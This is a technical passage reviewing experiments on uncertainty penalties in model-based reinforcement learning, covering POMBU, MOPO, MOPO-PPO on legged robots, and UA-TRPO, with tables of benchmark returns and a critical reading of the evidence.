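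The probability factor, which POMBU's penalty doesn't have, is one likely reason for this sensitivity. For continuous actions it is a density, and with six motors the peak density rises more than a thousandfold when the policy's standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.3. A weight that is far too weak early in training can therefore be far too strong later.

Two other methods monitor the average of |ρ − 1| but leave it out of the objective. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) drops clipping and stops training on a batch once the average crosses a threshold. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* keeps clipping and lowers the learning rate when the distance estimated from this average exceeds ε/2, or raises it when the distance is well below that. Both rules respond only to the total amount of change, so they don't distinguish changes to familiar actions from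 changes to uncertain ones.

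## Experiments with the penalised update

Most direct evidence on whether POMBU's penalty helps a robot learn comes from the original paper, which Zhou and colleagues posted in 2019 and published in 2020. They compared POMBU with five other algorithms on four simulated robots, then varied α and β on one robot.

### The set-up

The robots are simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator used in many of the field's standard tests. Swimmer has two motors, Half Cheetah and the two-legged Walker2d have six each, and Ant has eight. All four earn reward for forward speed and lose a little for large actions. Ant and Walker2d also lose reward when their bodies stray from a target height. Each episode lasts 200 steps. POMBU collected about 100,000 real steps for Swimmer, 200,000 for Half Cheetah, 400,000 for Walker2d and 600,000 for Ant.

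The ensemble had five networks, and the experiments used ε = 0.15, α = 0.5 and β = 10 for all four robots. Each result is an average over at least three complete training runs (seeds), each with its own random starting weights and random choices.

Of the five competing algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) learn without a model, while ME-TRPO and SLBO use one. SLBO is derived from a guarantee of steady improvement. The fifth, MEPPO, is POMBU's own code with α and β set to zero, so it runs plain PPO on imagined rollouts from the ensemble. ME-TRPO, SLBO and MEPPO otherwise kept their default settings.

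Zhou and colleagues report that POMBU learned faster than the other algorithms on all four robots, ended with higher returns, and roughly matched what PPO and SAC achieved with at least a million real steps. They give exact figures for Half Cheetah and only learning curves for the other three robots.

### Half Cheetah after 200,000 real steps

The last two rows give the best average return that SAC and PPO reached with about five times as much real data. The number after ± is the standard deviation across seeds.

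| Algorithm | Return | Real steps | Imagined steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMBU | 852 ± 21 | 200,000 | 120 million | 12.05 |
| SLBO | 704 ± 70 | 200,000 | 10 million | 3.91 |
| SAC | 615 ± 64 | 200,000 | none | 0.87 |
| ME-TRPO | 483 ± 136 | 200,000 | 50 million | 6.35 |
| MEPPO | 449 ± 226 | 200,000 | 80 million | 10.17 |
| PPO | −38 ± 16 | 200,000 | none | 0.04 |
| SAC, longer training | 741 ± 88 | 989,000 | none | 4.18 |
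| PPO, longer training | 218 ± 63 | 978,000 | none | 0.19 |

POMBU's cheetah earned a return of 852 over 200 steps, or about 4.3 points per step, so its average speed was at least 4.3. MEPPO's ran about half as fast. POMBU also beat SAC's best result with a fifth of the real data, although it needed about three times as much computing time.

ME-TRPO and MEPPO scored almost the same. ME-TRPO uses TRPO's limit on imagined data and MEPPO uses PPO's clipping, and neither limit responds to the model's uncertainty. The two algorithms ran on different code, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view that the choice of limit matters less than errors in the learned model.

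The comparison between POMBU and MEPPO is the most informative because they share their code. The gap of 403 points does not isolate the effect of the penalty, though, because MEPPO also lacks the exploration bonus and probably the separate exploration policies. MEPPO uses 80 million imagined steps, the same number POMBU uses for its main policy. POMBU's exploration policies use the remaining 40 million of its 120 million steps and probably account for most of its extra two hours.

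SLBO's score of 704 is another reason for caution. SLBO did not use POMBU's penalty and took a twelfth of the imagined steps, yet its score was more than 60% of the way from MEPPO's to POMBU's. The paper does not test the algorithm that Janner and colleagues published in the same year, which later became a common starting point for model-based methods.

With only three seeds, the averages are also uncertain. If POMBU and MEPPO were equally good on average, three runs of each would show a difference this large relative to the spread about 9% of the time (Welch's t-test). The evidence that POMBU is more consistent is somewhat stronger than the evidence that its average is higher. If returns are normally distributed and both algorithms vary equally between seeds, standard deviations as far apart as 21 and 226 would occur by chance about 2% of the time. POMBU's lead on the other three robots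 adds support for a higher average, but the paper gives no figures for those leads.

### Varying the penalty and the bonus separately

To separate the two uses of σ, Zhou and colleagues varied α and β on the 200-step Half Cheetah task. They tried α at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. After 200,000 real steps, 0.5 and 0.75 gave the highest returns and the smallest differences between seeds. Setting β to 10 instead of 0 also raised the average return and reduced the variation.

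Both parts therefore seem to help, at least on this robot. The paper shows the results only as curves, so it is unclear how many of the 403 points come from each part. The test also guided the choice of settings on the same task that provides the headline figures, which gives POMBU a small advantage over competitors that ran with their defaults.

A large α slowed learning at the start. The first ensemble trains on only 10 runs, or 2,000 real steps, so σ is large almost everywhere and few advantages exceed ασ. The policy hardly changes until the exploration policies have collected more data. A penalty that is best after 200,000 real steps may therefore be a poor choice when only 20,000 are available.

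### What changed during training

The paper's appendix reports several quantities through training at each value of α, again on Half Cheetah. The first is the gap between the return in the learned model and the return in the real environment. With α = 0, the predicted return was unstable and far above the real return early in training, which is characteristic of model exploitation. Even α = 0.25 reduced the gap considerably. This is the most direct evidence that the penalty works as intended, because the gap measures model exploitation.

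The second quantity, the average KL divergence between the policies before and after each update, fell as α rose. It was close to zero early in training, when the models were least accurate. With α = 0.75 it never exceeded 0.001, a tenth of TRPO's usual limit. If an update changed only the average torque of one motor, a KL divergence of 0.001 would correspond to a shift of 4.5% of the policy's standard deviation, compared with 14% at TRPO's limit. One round of training has twenty updates. If they all shifted the torque in the same direction, the total shift would be 0.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.8 at TRPO's limit.

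At a KL divergence of 0.001, clipping can affect at most about 30% of the actions. The penalty therefore seems to have limited the size of most updates in these runs with α = 0.75, as well as their direction, probably because it reduces the objective's slope even for changes it allows.

The penalty may help because it distinguishes between actions, or simply because it makes every update smaller. Smaller updates alone would reduce model exploitation, since the policy would stay closer to the data. They could also preserve exploration. Zhou and colleagues found that the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, fell more slowly with smaller steps, which they suggest led to better exploration over many rounds.

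The paper does not report two experiments that could settle the question. One would run MEPPO with a smaller ε or a lower learning rate, tuned as carefully as α. The other would replace each σ with the average σ of its batch. This would keep the penalty's overall strength, including its caution early in training, but would penalise familiar and uncertain actions equally. If this second version did as well as POMBU, the action-by-action estimates would add nothing.

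The appendix also reports that a small α led to a lower estimated probability of improvement. This is weak evidence, because the estimate depends on the same models and the same σ as the penalty. The plotted quantity is also unclear, since the appendix defines it as the clipped objective, which is not a probability.

### Tasks of 1,000 steps

Zhou and colleagues also trained POMBU on 1,000-step versions of the four tasks to test how well it works when model errors compound for longer. They again used 200,000 real steps, collecting four real runs and making 30 policy updates in each of 50 rounds.

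The comparison includes three more model-based algorithms. STEVE combines an ensemble of models with an ensemble of Q functions. MBMPO trains a policy that can adapt quickly to any network in an ensemble. PETS uses its ensemble to plan each action instead of training a policy.

| Robot | POMBU | STEVE | MBMPO | SLBO | ME-TRPO | PETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,010 ± 91 | 552 ± 190 | 706 ± 147 | 728 ± 123 | 282 ± 18 | 1,852 ± 141 |
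| Half Cheetah | 3,672 ± 8 | 7,965 ± 1,719 | 3,639 ± 1,186 | 1,098 ± 166 | 2,284 ± 900 | 2,795 ± 880 |
| Swimmer | 144 ± 23 | 149 ± 81 | 85 ± 99 | 42 ± 18 | 30 ± 10 | 22 ± 25 |
| Walker2d | −565 ± 129 | −26 ± 328 | −1,546 ± 217 | −1,278 ± 428 | −1,609 ± 658 | 260 ± 537 |

POMBU came first on Ant, second on Half Cheetah and Swimmer, and third on Walker2d. It did better on average across the four robots than any other algorithm, but it lost by a wide margin on two of them. On Half Cheetah, STEVE's average return was more than twice POMBU's. On Walker2d, only PETS had a positive average return. POMBU's return of −565 is about what the robot would get by staying 0.43 units below its target height of 1.3 without moving forwards, so it had probably not learned to walk.

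Zhou and colleagues describe these results as comparable to those of STEVE and PETS and better than those of the other algorithms. That is a fair summary of the ranks, but the algorithms' relative performance varied widely between robots. POMBU scored almost four times as much as STEVE on Ant but less than half as much on Half Cheetah, so a different choice of tasks could have changed the overall ranking.

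POMBU's results on Half Cheetah varied very little, with a standard deviation of 8 on a return of 3,672. The algorithm may have learned reliably, or all the runs may have settled on a similar gait, with the penalty then discouraging changes to the policy. The second explanation would fit STEVE's much higher but more variable scores. The paper reports no experiment that distinguishes the two explanations, and other differences between the algorithms could also explain why their results differ.

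This comparison is less controlled than the one with 200 steps. Zhou, Li and Wang copied some of the competitors' scores from a 2019 benchmark by Tingwu Wang and colleagues instead of running those algorithms alongside POMBU. They also changed POMBU's α for Half Cheetah and Ant, in opposite directions. If the best α depends on the robot, users have to collect real data to find it, and the 200,000 steps in the table don't include that data.

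### Noise and random seeds

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well POMBU performs with less accurate models. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the cheetah's observations, which makes the dynamics harder to learn, and trained POMBU and ME-TRPO with several seeds. They repeated the comparison without the noise on the 1,000-step task. In both cases, POMBU's runs were similar to each other while ME-TRPO's varied greatly, and POMBU's worst run beat ME-TRPO's best.

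The difference is clear, but ME-TRPO and POMBU differ in their policy optimiser, data collection and code as well as in the penalty. The appendix's comparisons with MEPPO, on noisy and 1,000-step tasks, come closer to testing the uncertainty terms, but the penalty and the bonus still change together.

The noise test covers only random observation noise, which affects all five networks in the same way, whereas the penalty targets errors where the networks' predictions differ. A harder test would cause all the networks to learn the same wrong dynamics, for example by making them too simple to represent the contact between foot and ground. The noise tests, the tests of α and β, and the training diagnostics all used Half Cheetah, so the evidence for how the penalty works comes from one robot.

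### Later tests by other researchers

Luis and colleagues ran the most detailed later tests of a part of POMBU. In exploration experiments, they compared their own version of POMBU's recursion with their exact equation and with the plain variance across Q networks. These experiments bear on POMBU's exploration bonus and the quality of its σ, but not on the penalty or its combination with PPO.

The exact equation beat POMBU's estimate in DeepSea, a square grid world with a reward in the far corner. To reach it, the agent must move right at every step, and each move to the right gives a small negative reward. Across 1,000 runs and five seeds, POMBU's estimate still helped the agent find the reward sooner than posterior sampling, a strong exploration method that picks one plausible model at a time and acts as if it were true.

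The second grid had seven connected rooms and a 5% chance that a move would go astray. The recursions, including POMBU's, did much better there than the plain variance of Q, which was too large and kept the agent exploring for too long. So POMBU's way of adding up local uncertainties was useful in small environments, even though it was not the most accurate.

The results were less clear on three simulated robots (the cheetah, the walker and the ant) in another physics simulator. An agent that averaged its Q networks and ignored their disagreement already performed well, and the recursions improved on it only somewhat. Luis and colleagues used ten seeds, more than three times the minimum in the POMBU paper, and still wrote that "we cannot make broad claims based on these results". The same caution applies to the POMBU paper's experiments.

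Luis and colleagues also varied the number of networks, which Zhou, Li and Wang kept at five. All the methods improved with larger ensembles, but ensemble size mattered more for the plain variance of Q than for the exact equation. Luis and colleagues suspect that estimates of local uncertainty need fewer networks because the quantities are small. If so, five networks may be enough for POMBU's recursion, but these tests don't show that five are enough for the penalty.

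In their follow-up, Luis and colleagues kept POMBU's estimate in the grid worlds but left it out of the continuous-control tests, where its local term was often close to zero. If σ is that small, a penalty with α = 0.5 has little effect unless the advantages are small too. Such a small effect is hard to reconcile with the strong effect of α in the POMBU paper. The two groups used different tasks, reward scales and networks, and neither reports σ alongside the size of the advantages, so the conflict remains unresolved.

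Published re-runs of the full algorithm by other groups are hard to find, although its code is public. Researchers still cite the paper, for example in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025). Independent re-runs matter because implementation can change a result as much as the method does. In an offline comparison, Luis and colleagues' version of MOPO, which penalises rewards, scored 66.8, while the original code scored 49.4 on the same data.

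## Penalising the reward instead of the update

Most later methods that make a policy cautious about an imperfect learned model apply the penalty earlier than POMBU does. They subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each predicted reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model may be for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary algorithm such as soft actor-critic (SAC) or PPO then trains on the imagined rollouts as if the penalised reward were the real one, so the policy optimiser needs no change. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known version of this design and was developed for offline learning, where no new data can correct the model's errors.

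### A lower bound on the real return

The argument for MOPO starts from the gap between a policy's return in the learned model and its return in the real environment. Yu and colleagues split this gap into contributions from single steps:

J_model(π) − J_real(π) = γ · average, over imagined rollouts, of the sum of γ^t · G(s_t, a_t)

G(s, a) is the average of V(s′) over the next states the model predicts, minus its average over the real next states, where V is the policy's value in the real environment. If the model predicts that the cheetah will be in a posture with value 60, and its real next posture has value 50, G is 10.

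The proof uses a run that follows the learned model for the first j steps and the real environment afterwards. With j = 0 the run is entirely real, and as j grows it becomes entirely simulated. Raising j by one replaces one real transition with a predicted one, which changes the return by γ^(j+1) times the average G at that step. Adding up these changes over all j gives the gap between the simulated and real returns.

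The lower bound follows in four steps:

1. Rearrange the identity. The real return equals the average, over imagined rollouts, of the discounted sum of r − γG. This is exact if the reward formula is known.
2. Replace G with its absolute value. This can only lower the sum, and it removes the need to know whether the model is too optimistic or too pessimistic.
3. G still depends on the real dynamics and the real V, which are both unknown. Bound its size by c · d, where d is the distance between the predicted and the real distributions over next states, and c limits how strongly V can respond to that distance.
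4. Replace d with an estimate u that is at least as large as d for every state and action, and set λ = γc.

The result is

J_real(π) ≥ average, over imagined rollouts, of the sum of γ^t · (r − λu)

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the learned model, so an algorithm can maximise it without real data. The condition in step 4 is demanding because training searches through many policies and favours those with high penalised returns, so u has to be large enough for any policy the search may reach. For one fixed policy, u would only have to cover the error on average along that policy's rollouts.

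The choice of distance determines how useful the bound is. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, V is at most 1/(1 − γ) in size, and d can be the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and real probabilities. With γ = 0.99, λ is then 99. A model that puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states has d = 0.02, so the penalty is about 2 per step, twice the largest possible reward. The alternative is to measure the distance between the predicted and real next states, and to assume that V changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. If that amount is 5 and the predicted state is 0.1 away from the real one, the penalty is about 0.5. Yu and colleagues generally prefer the first option because the assumption behind the second is "generally impossible to verify" from a fixed data set.

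They also prove a guarantee for the policy that maximises the penalised return. Let e(π) be the discounted sum of u along the imagined rollouts of a policy π. Then for every π,

real return of the learned policy ≥ J_real(π) − 2λ · e(π)

The factor of 2 appears because the penalty λ · e(π) is subtracted from π's return in the model, and the model may already underestimate that return by up to the same amount. Suppose the policy that collected the data has a real return of 50 and a λ · e of 2, a moderately different policy has 70 and 8, and a very different one has 100 and 40. The learned policy's real return is then at least 46, 54 and 20 respectively, and since all three bounds hold, it is at least 54. The learned policy can therefore move away from the data when the gain in return exceeds twice the possible error.

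### MOPO in practice

MOPO modifies MBPO, Janner and colleagues' algorithm, which trains SAC on short imagined rollouts that start from recorded states. In MOPO's benchmark runs, these rollouts last one or five steps, which keeps them close to the data. By default, u is the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state and reward. Yu and colleagues write that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they treat λ as a hyperparameter. The estimator measures the noise that individual networks predict, not the disagreement between them, although the survey *World Models* (2026) lists MOPO among the uses of ensemble disagreement. The predicted noise is in principle aleatoric, whereas the errors a policy can exploit are epistemic.

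On 12 data sets from the D4RL benchmark, MOPO scored higher than MBPO on 11 and averaged 36.7 against MBPO's 23.5, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The exception was a data set collected by a mixture of a fully trained and a partly trained policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot. On it, MOPO scored 24, MBPO scored 56, and a policy that imitated the data scored 112. If u is a valid bound and small on familiar data, and SAC finds the best policy, the theorem implies that MOPO cannot fall so far below the policies that collected the data. The practical algorithm must therefore have failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

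The scores also overstate the performance an offline user could expect. For most data sets, Yu and colleagues tried two rollout lengths and two values of λ and reported the best final performance, but a user without access to the real environment could not identify which settings produced it.

Four more tests varied the penalty. Two used data recorded while a policy was still learning the standard task. In the other two, the task differed from the one in the data. A cheetah that had learned to run had to jump, and an ant that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average returns over six runs.

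| Penalty | Half Cheetah | Walker2d | Cheetah, jumping | Ant, angled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Disagreement between networks | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| The model's true error | 6,984 ± 148 | not run | 3,819 ± 136 | not run |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |

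The penalty made no difference to the average score on Half Cheetah, where the data cover the task well, but it mattered far more on tasks where the policy had to go beyond the data. The size of the effect on jumping is uncertain, because MBPO, which also has no penalty, averaged 2,971 there. On the angled run, both versions without the penalty scored close to zero. The penalty did not make every new task possible. When the ant had to run at 60 degrees, MOPO scored less than half as much as the best run in the data, and at 90 degrees its return was negative.

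MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time as MOPO, ends an imagined rollout as soon as the uncertainty crosses a threshold. MOPO instead lets the policy take a few uncertain actions and return to familiar states if the reward outweighs the penalty.

### Which policy wins in the end

POMBU's penalty, α · |ρ − 1| · σ, is zero when the policy does not change, however uncertain its actions are. A reward penalty applies at every imagined step, whether or not the policy is changing. The two penalties can therefore lead to different final policies even with the same uncertainty estimates.

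Suppose the cheetah can run with gait A, which the data cover well, or gait B, which they barely cover. The model predicts a return of 100 for A, and σ is 2 for A and 15 for B. To make the penalties comparable, suppose the reward penalty also totals 2 points over a run with A and 15 with B. With α = 0.5, POMBU's objective favours moving probability from one gait to the other only if their predicted returns differ by more than 0.5 · (2 + 15) = 8.5.

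| Predicted return of B | Gait the policy mostly uses now | With the update penalty | With the reward penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | A | Moves to B | Stays with A (98 against 95) |
| 110 | B | Stays with B | Moves to A |
| 105 | A | Stays with A | Stays with A (98 against 90) |
| 95 | B | Stays with B | Moves to A (98 against 80) |

In the first row, the predicted gain of 10 exceeds POMBU's threshold. It does so again in the next update, because POMBU measures each change from the newest policy. The policy ends up using B all the time, and the penalty on B is then zero. Clipping affects only how many updates this takes. In the last row, the update penalty keeps the policy on a gait with a lower predicted return. Raising α to 1 would prevent the switch in the first row, but a policy that already used B would then keep it until B's predicted return fell below 83.

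The update penalty therefore discourages changes to the policy's current behaviour, whatever it is, so the final policy depends on the starting one. The reward penalty changes the ranking of the gaits, so in principle training ends at the same gait from either starting policy.

How much this matters depends on whether new data arrive. In POMBU's loop, a policy that uses B also collects real data on B, so σ shrinks and the prediction improves. If the true return of B is 40, the next round of training is likely to reveal it. Offline, the prediction for B stays at 110. Nadjahi and colleagues objected to limits around a moving policy in offline learning for the same reason. The reward penalty instead makes the policy avoid B even if B really does return 110, and in a loop with new data that policy would also collect no data on B unless a separate exploration policy tried it.

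The reward penalty also affects earlier decisions through the value function. If a leap carries a penalty of 5, a stride three steps before it loses about 4.9 points of Q at γ = 0.99, even if the stride itself is perfectly predictable. POMBU's σ also includes uncertainty from later steps, but it adds variances instead of penalties, which fits errors that are independent across steps. Over 200 steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 each, σ is 1.4, while a reward penalty with u = 0.1 and λ = 1 adds up to 20. The larger total is the better fit when errors persist from step to step.

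If σ is the same for all actions, the update penalty still slows all learning, whereas a reward penalty u that is the same everywhere leaves the best policy unchanged, because every run of the same length loses the same amount. A reward penalty therefore cannot succeed merely by making updates smaller, but the POMBU experiments do not rule out that explanation for the update penalty. In tasks that end when the robot falls, however, a uniform reward penalty can change the best policy, because a penalty at every step favours shorter runs.

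Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best α unchanged, but λ has to grow tenfold if u measures errors in the predicted state. A value of λ that works for one robot and reward formula may therefore not work for another.

### MOPO-PPO and the robotic world model

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) combines the reward penalty with PPO for walking robots, in an algorithm called MOPO-PPO. Like POMBU, MOPO-PPO uses both PPO's limits and an uncertainty penalty, but it applies the penalty to the reward. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, and the model's name changed from RWM-O to RWM-U.

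The main robot is ANYmal D, which has four legs and 12 joints. Its learned model is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. It uses the last 32 time steps, or 0.64 seconds, to predict the robot's next speed, tilt, joint positions, joint velocities and torques. During training, the network feeds its own predictions back in for eight steps, so the training error includes mistakes that build up along a rollout.

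Five small networks, called heads, sit on top of the shared recurrent part, and each predicts a mean and a variance for the next observation. The predicted observation is the average of the five means, and u is their variance, so halving the disagreement between the heads cuts the penalty to a quarter. In a test on ANYmal D, u rose with the actual prediction error over the rollout, while the variance that the heads predicted stayed low. This correlation is weaker than the condition in MOPO's theorem, which requires u to be at least as large as the error everywhere.

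Each round of MOPO-PPO has three steps:

1. Start 4,096 imagined robots from recorded observations and run the policy in the learned model for 100 steps, or two seconds.
2. Subtract λu from every predicted reward.
3. Update the policy with PPO, using a clip range of 0.2, a KL divergence target of 0.01 and five passes over the batch.

After 2,500 rounds, the policy has trained on about a billion imagined steps, or 237 days of motion. The model itself was trained on six million recorded steps, or about 33 hours. The rollouts are also 20 to 100 times as long as the one-to-five-step rollouts in MOPO's benchmark runs. Li and colleagues argue that walking requires such long rollouts. They chose PPO because it has proved more reliable than SAC for legged robots.

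### Too little and too much penalty

Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of λ and compared the reward in the learned model with performance outside it.

| λ | Reward in the learned model | Behaviour outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | High | Collisions, or no walking at all |
| 1.0 | Rises steadily | Stable walking |
| 2.0 or more | Limited, because the policy stays where uncertainty is low | Stands still or makes small movements |

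Tests on the physical ANYmal D and the 29-joint humanoid Unitree G1 gave the same pattern for λ values of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0. The paper shows these tests in photographs and videos and gives no scores for each λ, but the failures at both ends are large enough to see without statistics. The usable range is narrow. Half the best value led to falls or collisions, and twice the best value produced a robot that barely moved. Finding the right λ takes trials on the robot or in a trusted simulator, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

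Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, independently reproduced part of this experiment. The published code covered only the version that collects new data, so they rebuilt the offline pipeline. They recorded six million steps of a simulated ANYmal D and trained a five-headed model on them. As λ increased from zero, their policy visited states where the model was less uncertain and earned a lower imagined reward, and the gap between the imagined and the simulated return narrowed.

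The reproduction confirms the direction of the effect with new code and new data, though only in simulation, and it reports the results only as curves. A narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean a better policy, because a very large λ can close the gap by producing a useless policy, such as a robot that stands still and so has an easily predicted return. The reproduction supports the claim that the penalty reduces model exploitation, but it gives no independent support for 1.0 as the best value.

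Zymla and colleagues also tested the original group's released model. On their data, its predictions were about as inaccurate as always predicting the average observation. The two data sets came from differently trained policies, so this does not refute the original results, but it suggests that such a model may be of little use outside its training data.

Another experiment in the same paper is a useful template for testing penalties. While training the model, Zymla and colleagues used the heads' disagreement to set each rollout's length, which cut the number of rollout steps by 72%. They then replayed the same sequence of lengths without using the uncertainty and got the same accuracy. The benefit therefore came from the schedule, and the uncertainty estimate was one way to find it. A similar control for POMBU would replay the size of its updates without using σ for individual actions.

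### PPO's limits without the penalty

Li and colleagues compared four model-based algorithms that combine two choices, whether to penalise uncertainty and whether to optimise with SAC or PPO:

| | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no ensemble | MBPO | MBPO-PPO |
| Ensemble and reward penalty | MOPO | MOPO-PPO |

MBPO-PPO is the important control because it has PPO's clipping and KL target but no protection against model errors. The tests used simulations of ANYmal D, Unitree G1 and a robot arm reaching for a target, with four data sets for each. The data sets ranged from an untrained policy's movements to an expert's.

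MOPO-PPO did best across the three robots. MBPO-PPO performed adequately on the arm when the data covered the task well, but on the walking robots it produced collisions and falls. The SAC versions, including MOPO, which has the penalty but none of PPO's limits on updates, were competitive on the arm but much weaker at walking. On the walking tasks, neither the penalty nor PPO was enough alone. However, SAC and PPO differ in much more than their limits on updates, so MOPO's poor walking results provide little evidence about the effect of clipping in particular.

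MBPO-PPO differs from MOPO-PPO in both the ensemble and the penalty. The runs with a small λ are a cleaner test because they change only the penalty's strength and keep the same five heads, clip range and KL target. These runs also failed. In offline training with long rollouts, PPO's limits on policy updates did not prevent model exploitation.

Small policy updates can add up to a large change. At a KL divergence of 0.01, which allows a shift of about 14% of the policy's standard deviation per update, 2,500 updates in the same direction can move the average target of one joint by about 350 standard deviations. A smaller clip range or KL target would slow the drift, but neither limit depends on the recorded data, so enough updates would still carry the policy into the same errors. On the project page, the ETH Zurich researchers write that PPO will "optimize against hallucinated dynamics"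 unless it receives information about which predictions are unreliable.

This conclusion applies to training without new data. An earlier version of the robotic world model used the same PPO method with no uncertainty penalty, and its policies worked on physical robots. According to Li and colleagues, that version relied on new data to correct the model as the policy changed. The update limits then only need to keep the policy close to the data until the next batch arrives. ME-TRPO and POMBU use their limits in the same way.

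Li and colleagues did not test an update penalty, so the experiments also leave open how one would perform in the offline setting. The example with gaits A and B suggests that it would delay exploitation and stop it only where the predicted gain stays below the threshold.

### Deployment on a real ANYmal D

The later version of the paper reports scores for MOPO-PPO on the physical ANYmal D, using data sets of one million steps that mix simulated and real recordings. The simulated part came from training a walking policy under varied conditions. The real part came from the same policy following random speed commands inside a fenced-off area, with little human supervision.

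| Training data or method | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated steps | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| The policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| PPO trained directly in a carefully tuned simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

With the best mixture, MOPO-PPO clearly beat the policy that had collected its data, so the penalty still allowed improvement on the recorded behaviour. Its lead over PPO in a tuned simulator is only 0.03, equal to the reported spread of its own score. The 200,000 real steps in that mixture correspond to about an hour of walking. The appendix gives this as the total real data collected, so it is unclear where the 400,000 and 600,000 real steps in the other rows came from.

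The scores fell sharply as real data replaced more of the simulated data. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the real recordings, which a safe policy produced and which therefore contain few failures. A model trained on few falls has little basis for predicting one. The first version of the paper had the subtitle *Learning Robotic Policies without a Physics Simulator*, but the later version recommends simulation as a safe source of failures.

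## Sampling error, variable returns and learned reward models

Several algorithms that have no learned model of the environment also subtract a measure of spread from their objective. Their formulas resemble POMBU's, but the spread has other causes, and an estimate made for one cause says little about the others. Suppose a new gait for the cheetah has a return of 100, "plus or minus 10". The 10 could come from any of these sources:

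| Source of the spread | What varies | How to estimate it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in a learned model | The prediction, from one network to another | Train an ensemble of models | More real data on the gait |
| Sampling error | The measured average, from one batch to another | Divide the variance within a batch by the batch size | A larger batch |
| Variable returns | The result, from one run to another | Measure the variance over many runs | A steadier gait |
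| Errors in a learned reward | The score, from one reward model to another | Train an ensemble of reward models | More human judgements |

### Sampling error in the gradient

UA-TRPO, the variant of TRPO by Queeney and colleagues, addresses the second row. TRPO multiplies the gradient g by the change in the policy's weights, x, to predict how much an update will gain. With few samples, the estimate of g is noisy. UA-TRPO starts from the bound of Achiam and colleagues and adds a term for this noise in three steps:

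1. For a small x, the surrogate improvement is about gᵀx and the average KL divergence is about ½ · xᵀFx. Achiam and colleagues' bound then becomes gᵀx − γM′/(1 − γ)² · √(xᵀFx).
2. The algorithm knows only ĝ, the average of n noisy samples of g. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of one sample. If the samples are independent and their noise has no heavy tails, the true g lies, with 95% probability, inside an ellipsoid around ĝ that is wide in noisy directions and narrow in the others.
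3. Assume the worst gradient in the ellipsoid for the update in question. This lowers the predicted gain ĝᵀx by R · √(xᵀΣx). For normally distributed noise and a policy with d weights, R² = (d + 2√(d · log 20) + 2 · log 20) / n.

The result is

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ ĝᵀx − γM′/(1 − γ)² · √(xᵀFx) − R · √(xᵀΣx)

The bound holds with 95% probability, ignoring the approximations in step 1. The middle term is TRPO's safeguard against the difference between the states that the old and new policies visit. It would remain even with unlimited data, while the last term shrinks as the batch grows.

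The standard deviation of the predicted gain is √(xᵀΣx / n), so the last term subtracts R√n standard deviations. That is about 72 for a policy with 5,000 weights, whereas 1.6 would be enough for a single update fixed in advance. The larger multiple is needed because the algorithm chooses its update using the same noisy estimate used to predict the gain, so the bound has to hold for every possible update at once.

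Like TRPO's original bound, this one would allow only tiny steps, so UA-TRPO instead uses its combined trust region, which limits ½ · xᵀ(F + cR²Σ)x with a tuned coefficient c. This limit changes the direction of an update as well as its length. Suppose two policy weights have the same estimated gradient and the same effect on the KL divergence, but one estimate has ten times the standard deviation of the other. If F is 1 for both weights and the noise term cR²Σ is 0.03 for one and 3 for the other, UA-TRPO moves the first weight about four times as far as the second, while TRPO would move both equally.

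Small batches also distort TRPO's estimate of F. For a policy with 5,000 weights, F has about 25 million entries, which a batch of 1,000 steps cannot determine. The estimate wrongly implies that changing the weights in many directions has no effect on the policy, so TRPO moves too far in those directions. UA-TRPO uses 200 random projections to find the directions that the data cover, restricts its updates to them, and averages its estimates over recent updates.

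Queeney and colleagues compared TRPO and UA-TRPO on Swimmer, Hopper, Half Cheetah and Walker2d. Each update used 1,000 real steps, which can be a single episode, and each algorithm trained for a million steps with 50 seeds. Almost 40% of TRPO's proposed updates had at least twice the intended KL divergence, and almost 20% had at least three times the intended amount. TRPO's line search detects and shortens such steps, so they waste computation more than they harm the policy. UA-TRPO's proposals stayed close to the intended size.

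UA-TRPO's average return was significantly higher than TRPO's on Hopper and not significantly different on the other three robots. Its main advantage was in the bad runs. The worst fifth of its seeds did at least as well as the worst fifth of TRPO's on all four robots, and on Hopper the worst fifth of TRPO's seeds got worse as training went on.

In another test, Queeney and colleagues shifted every component of the gradient estimate by one standard error in the direction opposite to its sign. TRPO and UA-TRPO both did worse, but UA-TRPO's average return was 98% higher than TRPO's on Half Cheetah and 66% higher on Walker2d. The size of the shift is realistic, but random sampling would almost never produce errors that oppose the estimate for all 5,000 weights at once. The test also uses the kind of error that UA-TRPO guards against, so its benefit in ordinary training is smaller than these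 percentages.

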